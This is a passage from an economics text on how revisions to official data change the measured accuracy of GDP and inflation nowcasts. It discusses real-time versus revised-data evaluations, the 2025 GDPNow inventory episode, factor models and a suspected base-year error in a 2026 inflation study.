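Stark and Croushore think inflation has higher ratios than output growth mainly because it is more persistent, as the two-lag formula would suggest. They allow that statisticians may also revise the two series differently. The lower ratios under the Schwarz criterion fit the formula too, because an equation with fewer lags has fewer revised inputs. The number of lags chosen by the Schwarz criterion hardly changed with the data vintage, while the AIC chose between one and five lags and at times quite different numbers for real-time and latest data. A shorter equation is less sensitive to revisions but not necessarily more accurate.

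In some quarters the forecasts varied more across vintages than the outcome did. Published growth for 1978Q3 has a range of 1.32 points, and the forecasts have a range of 3.54. This can happen even with small coefficients, because the forecasts depend on earlier quarters, which statisticians can revise far more than 1978Q3 itself.

These ranges roughly measure how much a tester can change an old forecast by downloading the data in a different year. They do not measure the uncertainty that a forecaster faced in 1975, since nearly all the vintages came later. They also depend on the two most extreme vintages, which is why the medians are lower than the means.

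### Coefficients from revised history

Most forecasters estimate their models on the latest vintage of data. In that vintage, last quarter's figure is a first estimate, the previous quarter's is a second estimate, and older figures have been revised many times (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, *Forecasting*, 2020). The coefficients therefore describe relationships among heavily revised figures, but the forecaster applies them to recent figures that have barely been revised.

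An example with invented numbers shows how learning from revised data can distort a nowcast. Suppose that GDP growth rises by 0.5 point for each point of revised growth in an indicator. The revised indicator has a variance of 4, and its first release contains unrelated measurement error with a variance of 1. The best coefficient for the first release is then 0.5 × 4/(4 + 1) = 0.4, because on average part of an unusual reading is error. If the first release is 3 points above average, a forecaster who learned the coefficient from revised data puts GDP growth 1.5 points above average instead of 1.2. A longer history of revised data would make the estimate of 0.5 more precise but would not move it closer to 0.4.

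The mismatch can also make a useless indicator look useful. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of "Real-Time" Data in Economic Forecasting*, consider an indicator whose first release contains no information about GDP. If statisticians later revise the indicator and GDP in the same direction, the two revised series are correlated, and the regression gives the indicator weight that it should not have in a nowcast.

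A conventional real-time evaluation reproduces this mismatch because it re-estimates the model on each old vintage. A pseudo-real-time evaluation removes it because the recent inputs have usually been revised several times too, so the test cannot measure how much the mismatch reduces accuracy.

### Estimation on figures of equal maturity

Koenig and colleagues propose estimating the model on data that have been revised as little as the data that will go into the nowcast. For each past quarter, the forecaster records the indicators as they stood at that time, never updates them, and uses the first release of GDP. Each quarter needs only a short snapshot of recent months instead of a full historical series, which reduces the archive work.

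They tested the idea with an equation that nowcasts US GDP growth from the last five monthly changes in employment, industrial production and real retail sales. The estimation sample begins in 1980, and the nowcasts cover the 32 quarters from 1990Q1 to 1997Q4. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points at an annual rate.

| GDP used in estimation | Indicators used in estimation | RMSE, January 1999 vintage | RMSE, advance estimate |
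|---|---|---|---|
| First release | Snapshot from each quarter | 1.40 | 0.78 |
| First release | First releases only | 1.59 | – |
| Latest at the time | Snapshot from each quarter | 1.62 | – |
| Latest at the time | Latest at the time | 1.71 | 1.07 |

Using data of equal maturity gave an RMSE 18% lower than the usual practice (bottom row) when forecasts were scored against the January 1999 figures, and 27% lower when they were scored against the advance estimate. The average forecast in the Blue Chip survey of professional economists had RMSEs of 1.48 and 0.99, respectively. A three-indicator equation did at least as well as the professionals, though 32 quarters are too few to be sure that it was better.

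Croushore summarises this work as favouring first-release data, which is right for GDP but not for the indicators. A snapshot from the end of March contains the revised January figure as well as newer ones, and discarding that revision raised the RMSE from 1.40 to 1.59.

Koenig and colleagues argue for using first-release GDP to estimate the equation, even when the goal is to predict the revised figure. If the revisions are unpredictable, they only add random variation that the indicators cannot explain, making the coefficients less precise. For an equation with one indicator, they calculate that using first releases lowers the expected squared error by 6.5% with 20 quarters of history but by only 0.7% with 200. Their own equation had 15 predictors and, for the first nowcast, 40 quarters of history, so first releases could help more there.

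The argument holds only if GDP revisions are news, meaning that they cannot be predicted from information available at the first release. Koenig and colleagues tested this condition, and their data narrowly met it. The indicators alone did not significantly predict GDP revisions (p = 0.45), but the indicators and the first GDP figure together came close to doing so (p = 0.055). The condition fails in Peru, where first releases were too low on average, and a model estimated on them would carry that shortfall into every nowcast of final GDP.

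The method can be adapted to such cases. In the working paper *Real-time Forecasting of Inflation and Output Growth*, Clements and Galvão arrange the vintages so that the estimation data are about as mature as the figures used to judge the forecast. In *Real-time forecasting of inflation and output growth with autoregressive models*, they report smaller gains than Koenig and colleagues. Lightly revised data lowered the RMSE by 2–4% in models with one variable and by 8% in models with several. They also find that the benefit depends on the kind of revision, so the 18% above may not be typical.

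A more ambitious remedy is to model the revisions and nowcast from estimates of the revised figures. Croushore doubts that this gains much for the United States. Revisions do not follow any simple statistical process, especially across benchmark revisions, and their predictable part comes mainly from seasonal factors and is small compared with the forecast error. The evidence he reviews is mixed. In a 1978 study, forecasts of disposable income had much larger errors when they ignored the revision process, but in a study from 2000, a simple model that ignored revisions did better than one that allowed for them.

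### Averaging many indicators

Models that average many indicators should suffer less from revisions, because upward revisions to some series offset downward revisions to others. Factor models rely on a similar kind of averaging. Suppose a model gives equal weight to N indicators, each with revisions of standard deviation σ, and the revisions to any two indicators have a correlation of ρ. The revision to their average has a standard deviation of

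σ × √[(1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N].

| Indicators | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |
| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.53σ | 0.74σ |
| 30 | 0.18σ | 0.48σ | 0.72σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.46σ | 0.71σ |

If revisions to different indicators are uncorrelated, using a hundred indicators removes 90% of the error that revisions cause. With a correlation of only 0.2, it removes about half, and most of that reduction comes from the first ten indicators. Revisions are often correlated, for example when a new base year affects many components of output at once.

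In 2005 Croushore knew of only one direct test, in which Ben Bernanke and Jean Boivin compared a factor model's forecasts from real-time data with those from the latest data. They used the part of their data that had vintages and found no significant difference. Croushore called this promising but warned that it might be specific to their case. *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions* (2020) similarly reports that the differences between real-time and revised-data performance are typically smaller in larger and more complex models. Averaging may not be the reason, because these models also shrink their coefficients, and by the two-lag formula smaller coefficients pass on less of any revision. Stark and Croushore also noticed that Bayesian methods, which use such shrinkage, seemed to reduce the effect of revisions.

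Averaging also has little to offer where the inputs hardly change. The main example is business surveys, whose compilers rarely alter past answers and mostly update the seasonal factors. Official series vary widely in how often they are revised. In *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), US figures were revised an average of 1.9 times for unemployment, 10.3 times for GDP and 12.9 times for payroll employment. These counts are more useful than the paper's revision sizes, which include a 15.1-point revision to annual GDP growth at the 2023 benchmark. That revision is so large that it probably comes from mixing levels with two base years.

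In a model that combines surveys with official data, the choice between final and real-time data affects the weights. Final figures for industrial production contain corrections that nobody had at the time, while surveys are hardly revised. A tester who uses final data therefore has better production figures than forecasters had, and may give the surveys too little weight. Heinisch found signs of this for German GDP in *Should Forecasters Use Real-Time Data to Evaluate Leading Indicator Models*. The vintage had very little effect on how individual indicator models compared with each other, but final data could understate the role of surveys in the best combination.

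### GDPNow and the inventories of June 2025

GDPNow is designed to anticipate one revision to its inputs, and in June 2025 this went wrong. Inventory investment is the amount firms add to their stocks in a quarter, and its contribution to GDP growth depends on how much it changes from the quarter before. A nowcast for the second quarter therefore needs a figure for first-quarter inventory investment, which BEA revises twice in the two months after first publishing it.

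Until BEA's third estimate is out, GDPNow calculates the previous quarter's figure itself from the Census Bureau's data on the value of inventories. Higgins explains that right after a GDP release, this figure is usually almost the same as BEA's. When the Census Bureau then revises its data, GDPNow can adjust before BEA does.

The method failed because of BEA's March adjustment for imported medicines, which the Census Bureau's data did not include. In mid-May, GDPNow's estimate of first-quarter inventory investment was $94 billion in 2017 dollars, and BEA's was $140 billion. Higgins warned that the model would switch to BEA's figure on 27 June, cutting the second-quarter nowcast by 0.8 point if neither number changed.

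The gap instead widened to $63 billion when BEA published a figure of $160 billion in late June. The $63 billion was about 0.27% of quarterly GDP at an annual rate, and annualizing the growth rate multiplies this by four, which gives the 1.08 points that Higgins calculates. In the two-lag formula, the coefficient on last quarter's inventory investment is negative.

Calculated Risk (2025), in *Q2 GDP Tracking*, quotes the Atlanta Fed's figures for the update. The last row but one is the remainder.

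| Contribution to 2025Q2 growth, percentage points | 18 June | 27 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net exports | 2.07 | 3.49 | +1.42 |
| Inventories | −0.42 | −2.22 | −1.80 |
| Everything else | about 1.8 | about 1.6 | about −0.1 |
| GDP growth nowcast, % | 3.4 | 2.9 | −0.5 |

The switch to BEA's figure explains about 60% of the fall in the inventory contribution, and new data for the second quarter presumably explain most of the rest. The headline nowcast fell by only half a point because net exports happened to improve in the same update.

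BEA had mentioned its adjustment in the April release, so the Atlanta Fed could have switched to the published $140 billion in May. That would have left a gap of $20 billion, or about 0.3 point. But the Atlanta Fed would have had to override a rule that had worked well for years, and to do so in the middle of a quarter, when it normally doesn't change its code.

The mistake affects scores for nowcasts made in May and June but not the final nowcast, because the model switched to BEA's figure a month before second-quarter GDP came out. A pseudo-real-time replay would not show the mistake, since the latest vintage includes BEA's adjustment from the start. To reproduce it, a tester would need to run the model on the old Census Bureau data and the old GDP figures, with the rule that switched between them.

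## How far scores on revised data depart from real-time scores

To measure how much revisions affect a score, a tester can run the same model twice, once on the old vintages and once on the latest data. The second run can use revised figures for the inputs, the outcome or both. Revising only the inputs shows how much the model gains from better data. Revising both adds the effect of scoring against a different outcome figure, which is sometimes larger.

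### US output and inflation, 1965–1999

Stark and Croushore made this comparison for 135 quarters, from 1965Q4 to 1999Q2. Their equation predicts US output growth from growth in the four previous quarters, and they re-estimated it every quarter on data going back to 1948. The real-time version used the vintage from the middle of each quarter, when the latest output figure was for the previous quarter, so its one-step forecasts are nowcasts, though they use no monthly data. The other version used the August 1999 vintage with the later quarters deleted.

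They scored both versions against each of three choices of outcome. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points at an annual rate, with real-time inputs before the slash and the latest inputs after it.

| Quarters | August 1999 outcome | Last vintage before a benchmark revision | Vintage seven quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–99 | 3.59 / 3.62 | 3.61 / 3.58 | 3.64 / 3.52 |
| 1970–74 | 4.39 / 4.86 | 4.78 / 5.11 | 4.60 / 4.95 |
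| 1975–79 | 4.70 / 4.28 | 4.85 / 4.57 | 4.98 / 4.23 |
| 1995–99 | 1.57 / 1.50 | 1.54 / 1.49 | 1.77 / 1.67 |

Over the whole period, the choice of inputs changed the RMSE by at most about 3%. This surprised Stark and Croushore, who had expected lower errors from the latest data because those data contain less measurement error and use the same definitions as the latest outcome.

The overall difference is small because larger differences in shorter periods partly cancel out. With the August 1999 outcome, using the latest inputs raised the RMSE by 11% in 1970–74 and lowered it by 9% in 1975–79. The same rise and fall appeared with all three outcomes, so the choice of outcome does not explain the change in direction. It might be due to chance, since each period has only 20 quarters and Stark and Croushore had not yet tested most of the differences for significance.

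Evaluations nevertheless often cover five years, because developers need most of their data for estimation. Stark and Croushore mention two well-known evaluations of about that length. A developer who tested this equation on revised data would have underestimated its real-time accuracy in the first half of the 1970s and overestimated it in the second half.

The gap for 1995–99 is small partly because statisticians had made few revisions to the data for those years by August 1999. A study done soon after its evaluation period will tend to find a small gap for the same reason, even if large revisions follow.

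The latest data had a clearer advantage for inflation, giving a lower RMSE and MAE in every subperiod. When errors were measured against the August 1999 outcome, the latest data lowered the full-period RMSE from 1.54 to 1.35 points and the MAE from 1.15 to 1.02. In 1975–79 the RMSE fell from 2.06 to 1.57. Inflation is more persistent than output growth, so the equation carries more of any revision to recent quarters into its prediction.

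Stark and Croushore also changed inputs and outcome together. They compared real-time forecasts scored against the last pre-benchmark vintage with forecasts from the latest data scored against the latest data. For output, the RMSEs were almost equal, at 3.61 and 3.63. For inflation, they were 1.73 and 1.35. Their other results make it possible to separate the two effects:

| Inflation RMSE, 1965–99 | Pre-benchmark outcome | August 1999 outcome |
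|---|---|---|
| Real-time inputs | 1.73 | 1.54 |
| Latest inputs | 1.61 | 1.35 |

The inputs account for 0.12 to 0.19 of the 0.38-point difference, depending on whether the inputs or the outcome change first. The rest comes from the outcome, because the 1999 figures for inflation were easier to predict with either set of inputs. The combined effect was proportionally largest in 1985–89, when the RMSE was 1.30 in real time and 0.70 on the latest data.

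Earlier studies disagreed about the size of the effect. Stark and Croushore cite Cole's 1969 finding that using preliminary data doubled the forecast error, and contrast it with an Italian study that found a much smaller effect. Many of these studies covered short periods because few vintages were available, so the subperiod results above may explain part of the disagreement.

### Frank Forecaster

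Stark and Croushore illustrate the danger of comparing scores on revised data with real-time scores through an invented analyst, Frank Forecaster, who has to forecast output growth and inflation for a financial company. Frank finds a paper that reports one-step RMSEs of 4.85 for output growth and 1.90 for inflation in 1975–79, but describes its model only vaguely. He downloads the data of August 1999, fits an equation with four lags to each series and gets RMSEs of 4.36 and 1.53. He concludes that his equations are better than the published ones, then learns that the paper used the same equations on the data available at the time.

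The numbers in the story are real and come from the comparison that changed both inputs and outcome. The two effects can be separated for Frank as well:

| RMSE, 1975–79 | Output growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time inputs, pre-benchmark outcome (the published paper) | 4.85 | 1.90 |
| Latest inputs, pre-benchmark outcome | 4.57 | 1.76 |
| Latest inputs, latest outcome (Frank) | 4.36 | 1.53 |

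In this order, better inputs account for a little over half of Frank's apparent gain for output and less than 40% for inflation. If he had fed his equation real-time data and used the August 1999 figures only for scoring, its RMSE for output would have been 4.70, and he would still have seemed to beat the paper. For inflation, the RMSE would have been 2.06, and he would have looked worse than the paper. The result also depends on the period. In 1970–74 he would have found an RMSE of 4.86 for output, compared with 4.78 in real time, and might have given up on an equation that was just as good as the published one.

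Croushore writes that the idea for the Philadelphia Fed's real-time data set came from a paper whose new model appeared to beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which he ran at the time. The researcher had tested the model only on the latest version of the data, while the survey's participants had forecast in real time. Nobody could rerun the test on the data available when each forecast was made, because no US archive of data vintages existed.

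### Factor models

Stark and Croushore's equations use only one series each, whereas most nowcasting models use many. Little evidence exists on how revisions affect the scores of factor models. According to Clements (2014), the great majority of studies that support using factor models relied on fully revised data.

The test by Bernanke and Boivin mentioned earlier is an exception. In *Monetary policy in a data-rich environment* (2003), they report that the advantage of large data sets did not seem to depend on using revised data. That advantage could stay the same even if forecasts from both large and small data sets were less accurate in real time.

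Schumacher and Breitung (2006), in *Real-time forecasting of GDP based on a large factor model*, examined the role of revisions in a factor model that estimates monthly German GDP. The model combines monthly and quarterly series that end on different dates. It fills the gaps with estimates based on the factors, recalculates the factors from the completed data, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

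Heinisch found that revisions had little effect on comparisons between indicator models for German GDP (*Should forecasters use real-time data to evaluate leading indicator models for GDP*). In a 2008 study of euro-area GDP forecasts, Marie Diron found that tests on revised data were reliable on average but misleading in some quarters.

### US nowcasts, 2000–2010

Liebermann's *Real-Time Nowcasting of GDP* (2010) separates the effects of inputs and outcome more fully. It covers US GDP growth in the 38 quarters from 2000Q4 to 2010Q1 and uses a factor model with 59 series. Giannone, Reichlin and Small, who developed the model, had tested it in pseudo-real time for 1995 to 2004. Liebermann rebuilt the data vintages for every day from October 2000 to June 2010.

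Revised data can enter this model through the monthly indicators, from which the model extracts the factors, and through past GDP growth, which the forecaster uses to estimate how GDP responds to the factors. Liebermann ran the model on all four combinations of real-time and revised data and scored each against both BEA's second estimate and revised GDP.

Revised inputs gave a lower mean squared error on average when the outcome was revised GDP. When the outcome was the second estimate of GDP, revised inputs did better early in the quarter, but real-time inputs did better on average from the beginning of the third month.

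The reversal makes sense if the nowcast and BEA's second estimate share the errors in early monthly reports, such as retail sales. Early in the quarter, the model has few such reports for the current period, so the shared errors do little to improve its score with real-time inputs. Liebermann does not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the earlier calculation for shared noise.

These results are for an average over many versions of the model with different numbers of factors and lags. For individual versions, neither real-time nor revised data consistently gave better scores. Liebermann used the average because the best version on real-time data was not always among the best on revised data. A tester who uses revised data to choose the number of factors may therefore miss the model that would have worked best in real time.

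Liebermann also changed only the outcome and kept the nowcasts from real-time data. The table shows the averaged factor model's RMSE relative to that of an equation that uses only past GDP growth, calculated from the published ratios of mean squared errors.

| Date of nowcast | Second estimate as outcome | November 2010 vintage as outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Survey deadline in the second month | 0.73 | 0.73 |
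| Start of the third month | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| End of the quarter | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Changing the outcome hardly affected the model's advantage over the simple equation, though it slightly increased that advantage at the end of the quarter. The Survey of Professional Forecasters had relative RMSEs of 0.63 and 0.64. Liebermann also cites a 2010 study by Tom Stark in which the survey's accuracy worsened as BEA revised GDP, but its performance relative to simple benchmarks changed little.

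Revisions could greatly change the error for a single quarter, especially in the 2007–2009 recession. For 2008Q2, both the model and the survey predicted growth near zero. BEA's second estimate was 3.2%, but by November 2010 the figure was 0.6%. A nowcast of zero would therefore have had an error of 3.2 points against the second estimate and 0.6 points against the revised figure. For 2008Q3, BEA lowered its estimate from −0.5% to −4.1%, so a nowcast that matched the second estimate would have missed the later figure by 3.6 points.

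### Google searches and euro-area GDP

Ferrara and Simoni (2020) based most of the results in *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?* on pseudo-real-time tests, then repeated one test with data vintages. They nowcast quarterly GDP growth each week from Google search volumes, a survey of economic sentiment and industrial production. Their model first selects the search categories most closely related to GDP, then shrinks the coefficients to avoid overfitting.

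The repeated test covers the euro area from 2014Q1 to 2016Q1 and uses vintages of GDP and industrial production. Ferrara and Simoni report that their main conclusions still held: nowcasts improved during the quarter, Google searches were useful before official data arrived, combining them with official data improved accuracy, and selecting among the search categories helped.

This is weak evidence that revisions don't matter. The test covered only nine calm quarters, and Ferrara and Simoni did not repeat it for the recession of 2008–2009. They also added past GDP growth, when available, to the real-time model, so the two models were not identical.

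Revisions also had few ways to affect these nowcasts. Statistical agencies generally do not revise the survey data, and industrial production for the current quarter enters the model only in week 11. In the first ten weeks, revisions could matter only through GDP, which Ferrara and Simoni used for estimation, for scoring and, in the real-time version, as an extra predictor.

The advantage from adding Google searches to official data was already uncertain in the pseudo-real-time test. These RMSEs are in percentage points of quarterly growth, not annualized:

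| Week of the quarter | With Google searches | Without Google searches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.175 | 0.181 |
| 9 | 0.164 | 0.190 |
| 11 | 0.222 | 0.193 |
| 13 | 0.208 | 0.202 |

Including Google searches lowered the RMSE in weeks 5 and 9 but raised it in weeks 11 and 13. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 over nine quarters are so small that revising GDP for one quarter could change their sign.

### Predictive intervals and rankings

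The studies above compare single-number forecasts. Michael Pfarrhofer's *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions* also compares the uncertainty around them. Its models are systems of equations in which each series depends on the past values of all the others. They forecast inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate for the United States and the euro area, one month, one quarter and one year ahead. The paper varies only the input data and scores every forecast against the final vintage, which has data to January 2019.

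Pfarrhofer used one of the smaller models to compare one-month-ahead intervals from real-time and revised data, each meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time. The real-time intervals were wider for both economies, and the difference was greater for the euro area. Intervals calculated from revised data would have made forecasters too confident.

Revisions explain only part of the extra width. The real-time data sets had missing values at the end, which the model had to estimate. The comparison data came from the final vintage, cut off at a chosen month, and lacked those gaps. Intervals for US interest rates were also wider, although interest rates are hardly revised, and Pfarrhofer attributes this to missing values in the other series. A pseudo-real-time test that imitates publication delays would include this part of the uncertainty, so its intervals should be closer to the real-time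 ones.

Pfarrhofer also ranked the models by how much probability they had assigned to the actual outcomes, and used Kendall's τ to compare the real-time ranking with the one from final data. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

For the United States, τ was close to 1 for much of the period, especially after 2010, but the one-quarter-ahead rankings on final and real-time data were almost unrelated during and just after the 2007–2009 recession. In the euro area, τ was often near zero or negative for one-month forecasts. A small model with constant coefficients ranked first on final data but second to last in real time. The euro-area rankings mostly agreed for forecasts one year ahead.

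The euro-area data had longer and less regular publication delays, so revisions did not necessarily cause the disagreement. It still shows that testing models on complete, final data can lead forecasters to choose the wrong one for short-term forecasts. This conflicts with the more reassuring German results, but the German models forecast GDP, and the two studies measured performance differently.

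### Eight inflation models, 2007–2026

In *Forecasting in the Fog*, published in August 2026, Louis Agyekum and Obed Obese compared four traditional and four machine learning models of US consumer price inflation. They forecast year-over-year inflation three, six and twelve months ahead, with 208, 206 and 204 forecasts respectively from February 2007 onwards. They changed only the inputs and scored every forecast against the revised consumer price index (CPI).

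The table gives the RMSE in percentage points, with real-time inputs before the slash and revised inputs after it.

| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from current inflation | 0.81 / 0.81 | 1.29 / 1.29 | 2.14 / 2.14 |
| Inflation's own last value, weighted | 0.83 / 0.83 | 1.38 / 1.38 | 2.01 / 2.01 |
| Phillips curve (inflation and unemployment) | 0.84 / 0.84 | 1.40 / 1.41 | 1.94 / 1.94 |
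| Regression on nine variables | 0.97 / 0.90 | 1.73 / 1.43 | 2.17 / 1.78 |
| Elastic net (nine variables, shrunk coefficients) | 0.91 / 0.85 | 1.49 / 1.39 | 2.00 / 1.77 |
| Random forest | 0.92 / 0.90 | 1.28 / 1.31 | 1.91 / 1.80 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.94 | 1.30 / 1.45 |
| Support vector regression | 1.12 / 1.05 | 1.42 / 1.35 | 1.68 / 1.67 |

The three simple models had almost identical scores on revised and real-time data. They use only consumer prices and, in one case, unemployment, and both series change little after publication. The nine-variable regression also uses GDP, payroll employment and a second price index. Its six-month RMSE was 1.43 on revised data and 1.73 in real time, 21% higher. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, was slightly more accurate in real time than on revised data at six and twelve months.

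Some rankings also changed. At twelve months, the nine-variable regression and the elastic net were more accurate than the Phillips curve on revised data but less accurate in real time. A researcher using only revised data would have concluded that the extra variables helped these models.

Agyekum and Obese found no statistically significant difference between real-time and revised scores, apart from one result that they attribute to a numerical fault. They describe the gaps as undetected in their sample rather than absent, for two reasons. First, forecasts made in neighbouring months for six or twelve months ahead have overlapping errors, so 200 of these errors contain much less information than 200 independent ones. Second, the inflation surge that began in 2021 dominated the scores.

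### GDP revisions of 4.5 points

The larger gaps in this study may partly reflect an error in the data. Agyekum and Obese report how much growth over the previous year changed between the first release and the final figure:

| Series | Average revision | Standard deviation | Largest revision | Base year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | −1.76 | 4.51 | 15.1 | moves forward at benchmark revisions |
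| Consumption price index (PCE) | +1.44 | 3.18 | 11.1 | moves forward at benchmark revisions |
| Payroll employment | −0.03 | 0.40 | 1.0 | none |
| Consumer price index (CPI) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.4 | unchanged |

The GDP figures are far too large to be ordinary revisions. Fixler and colleagues found that revisions to annualized quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 1.56 points. Growth over a year is roughly the average of four such rates, so its revisions should be smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points if revisions to different quarters are independent. The PCE figures are also implausible. PCE inflation stayed between about −1% and 7% over the period, so no genuine revision could have reached 11 points.

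A likely explanation is that the first-release growth rates were calculated from levels in vintages with different base years. When BEA moves the base year forward, real GDP jumps because it is now measured at higher prices, while the price index falls because it equals 100 in a later year. Growth calculated across the change is too high for GDP and too low for prices, so the final figure minus the first is negative for GDP and positive for prices, as in the table. Neither payroll employment, which has no base year, nor the CPI, whose base year did not change, shows unusual revisions.

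The sizes fit as well. If the base year moves forward five years at a time and prices rise by 2% a year, each move raises the level of real GDP by about 10% and lowers the price index by about 9%. Each move also distorts year-on-year growth for four quarters out of every twenty.

| | GDP, calculated | GDP, reported | PCE prices, calculated | PCE prices, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average revision | −2.1 | −1.76 | +1.9 | +1.44 |
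| Standard deviation | 4.2 | 4.51 | 3.8 | 3.18 |

This calculation ignores genuine revisions and uses round numbers, but it comes close to all four reported values. It is still an inference that only the study's code or data could confirm. Agyekum and Obese say they used year-on-year growth to avoid breaks in the base year, but that works only if both levels come from the same vintage.

Agyekum and Obese do not make clear whether the models' real-time inputs contain the same error. If they do, the error would undermine the study's most striking claim, that the random forest's reliance on PCE inflation was largely an artefact of using revised data. They measured each variable's importance with SHAP values, which average its contribution to a forecast over every order in which the variables could be added. For three-month forecasts, the average contribution of PCE inflation fell from 0.778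 on revised data to 0.039 in real time, while that of current CPI inflation rose from 0.223 to 0.834. They attribute the fall to early PCE figures containing little information.

If the inputs were faulty, real-time PCE inflation in the data set would be about 9 points too low for one year in five. A random forest would then correctly give it little or no weight, even though a forecaster at the time would have had a usable figure. The twentyfold difference in importance would reflect the error in the data set and would not measure the effect of hindsight.

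The error could also explain why the nine-variable regression performed so much worse in real time. Ordinary least squares is sensitive to extreme values, while tree-based methods are less so because they only split the data at thresholds. The gaps for the random forest and gradient boosting are smaller, and some have the opposite sign.

If the model inputs are correct, the importance result holds but needs a different explanation, because genuine revisions to PCE inflation are much smaller than 3 points and could hardly make the early figures useless. PCE and CPI inflation are highly correlated, so small changes in the data can make a random forest switch from one to the other with little effect on its forecasts. The difference in importance might arise mainly because the importance measure is unstable when two predictors contain nearly the same information. Recalculating PCE inflation from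 levels within each vintage and rerunning the random forest would distinguish between these explanations.

### When the gap is large, small or reversed

Croushore concludes from the literature that the effect of using real-time data depends on the specific exercise. A short calculation shows what it depends on when only the inputs change. Let e be the error of the real-time nowcast and d the amount by which revised inputs change the nowcast. The error with revised inputs is e − d, so

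MSE(revised) = MSE(real-time) + E[d²] − 2E[d·e].

Let b = E[d·e] / E[d²]. This is the slope from a regression of the real-time error on the change in the nowcast, without a constant. The formula becomes

MSE(revised) = MSE(real-time) + (1 − 2b) × E[d²].

Revised inputs improve the score only if b is above one half, meaning that on average more than half of the change they make to the nowcast corrects its error. If the change is unrelated to the error, the score gets worse. The table assumes a real-time RMSE of 2.0 points.

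| Typical change in nowcast (root mean square) | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 point | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 1.0 point | 1.73 | 2.00 | 2.24 |

The gap is small when using revised inputs hardly changes the nowcast. This happens when statisticians barely revise the inputs, as with consumer prices and surveys, when the model gives recent values little weight, or when the evaluation period is so recent that most revisions have yet to come.

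Revised data give much lower errors than real-time data only if the revisions change the nowcast a lot and bring it closer to the outcome. This is most likely for a persistent series when inputs and outcome come from the same vintage, because a new definition or method then moves last quarter's and this quarter's figures in the same direction. Stark and Croushore's inflation results fit this explanation. Using the latest inputs lowered the RMSE by 12% when the outcome also came from the latest vintage, but by only 7% when it came from the last vintage before a benchmark revision.

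The gap reverses when revised inputs move the nowcast away from the outcome. In Liebermann's study, this probably happened late in the quarter because the revised indicators contained corrections that BEA had not yet made to GDP. It may also happen with exchange rates. Croushore cites a study in which real-time data predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, but revised data did not. Exchange rates are never revised, and traders can react only to the figures they have seen, so later corrections may add noise to the forecast.

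Using revised data for the outcome as well as the inputs can widen the gap between revised-data and real-time scores, narrow it or reverse its sign. For inflation over the full period, the latest figures were easier to predict, so both changes lowered the RMSE. If revisions are news, a revised outcome is harder to predict from real-time data, and the higher error can cancel the benefit of revised inputs. Nearly equal scores, such as 3.61 and 3.63 for output growth, therefore do not prove that revisions had no effect on the model.

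Revisions can also change the ranking of models when they affect one model more than another. The benefit of adding a predictor is especially uncertain, because revised data may contain a relationship that was not visible at the time. Croushore found that consumer confidence did not help predict consumer spending out of sample, although it looked more useful on the latest data. He also cites a study in which the money supply helped predict output on revised data but not in real time. In both cases, a tester using revised data would have chosen the larger model, even though it would not have forecast better in real time.

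## Deciding whether one nowcast beats another

Changing the outcome can reverse the ranking of two models even when their nowcasts stay the same. A short formula shows when this happens.

### When a new outcome changes the ranking

Let a and b be two models' nowcasts for the same quarters, and r the revision from the first release to a later figure. Scoring against the later figure adds the same amount, E[r²], to both mean squared errors, so this term cancels in the difference between them:

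[MSE(a) − MSE(b)] against the later figure = [MSE(a) − MSE(b)] against the first release + 2E[(b − a)·r].

The ranking can change only if the gap between the nowcasts is related to the revision. Model b gains when statisticians revise growth up in the quarters where b's nowcast was higher and down where it was lower. A constant gap also matters if revisions are biased. In Peru, where first releases were too low on average, switching to the final figure for scoring favours the model with the higher nowcasts.

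In this invented example, a wins against the first release and b wins against the later figure:

| Quarter | First release | Later figure | Nowcast a | Nowcast b | (b − a) × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.00 |
| RMSE of a | 0.36 | 0.56 | | | |
| RMSE of b | 0.46 | 0.26 | | | |

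The last column averages 0.16, so the difference in MSE changes by 0.32, from −0.08 to +0.24.

If revisions are news, the extra term is zero on average, but it can be large by chance in a short sample. Suppose the two nowcasts typically differ by 0.5 point and revisions have the standard deviation of 1.56 that Fixler and colleagues found for the United States. A correlation of only 0.1 between the revision and the gap between the nowcasts then changes the difference in MSE by 0.16, enough to erase a 6% lead in RMSE over a model with an RMSE of 1.17. Chance correlations of 0.1 are common in a sample of 40 quarters.

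The New York Fed's nowcasts show a real flip. The bank has published weekly estimates from a dynamic factor model since 2016 and has reconstructed those for 2002 to 2015 from old vintages. Siliverstovs (2021), in *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality*, compared them with a forecast equal to average past growth. For the 65 quarters of economic expansion up to 2019, the nowcasts made in the week of the GDP release had these mean squared errors:

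| Outcome | New York Fed model | Historical mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance estimate | 1.68 | 1.85 | −9% |
| Third estimate | 2.63 | 2.52 | +4% |
| Vintage of September 2020 | 2.57 | 2.40 | +7% |

The model had a lower RMSE than the historical mean when scored against the advance estimate, but a higher one against the two later figures. The formula implies that BEA tended to revise growth down for quarters in which the model's nowcast was above the historical mean. But the RMSE gaps were only 5% and 3%, so the model and the historical mean were nearly tied in both cases.

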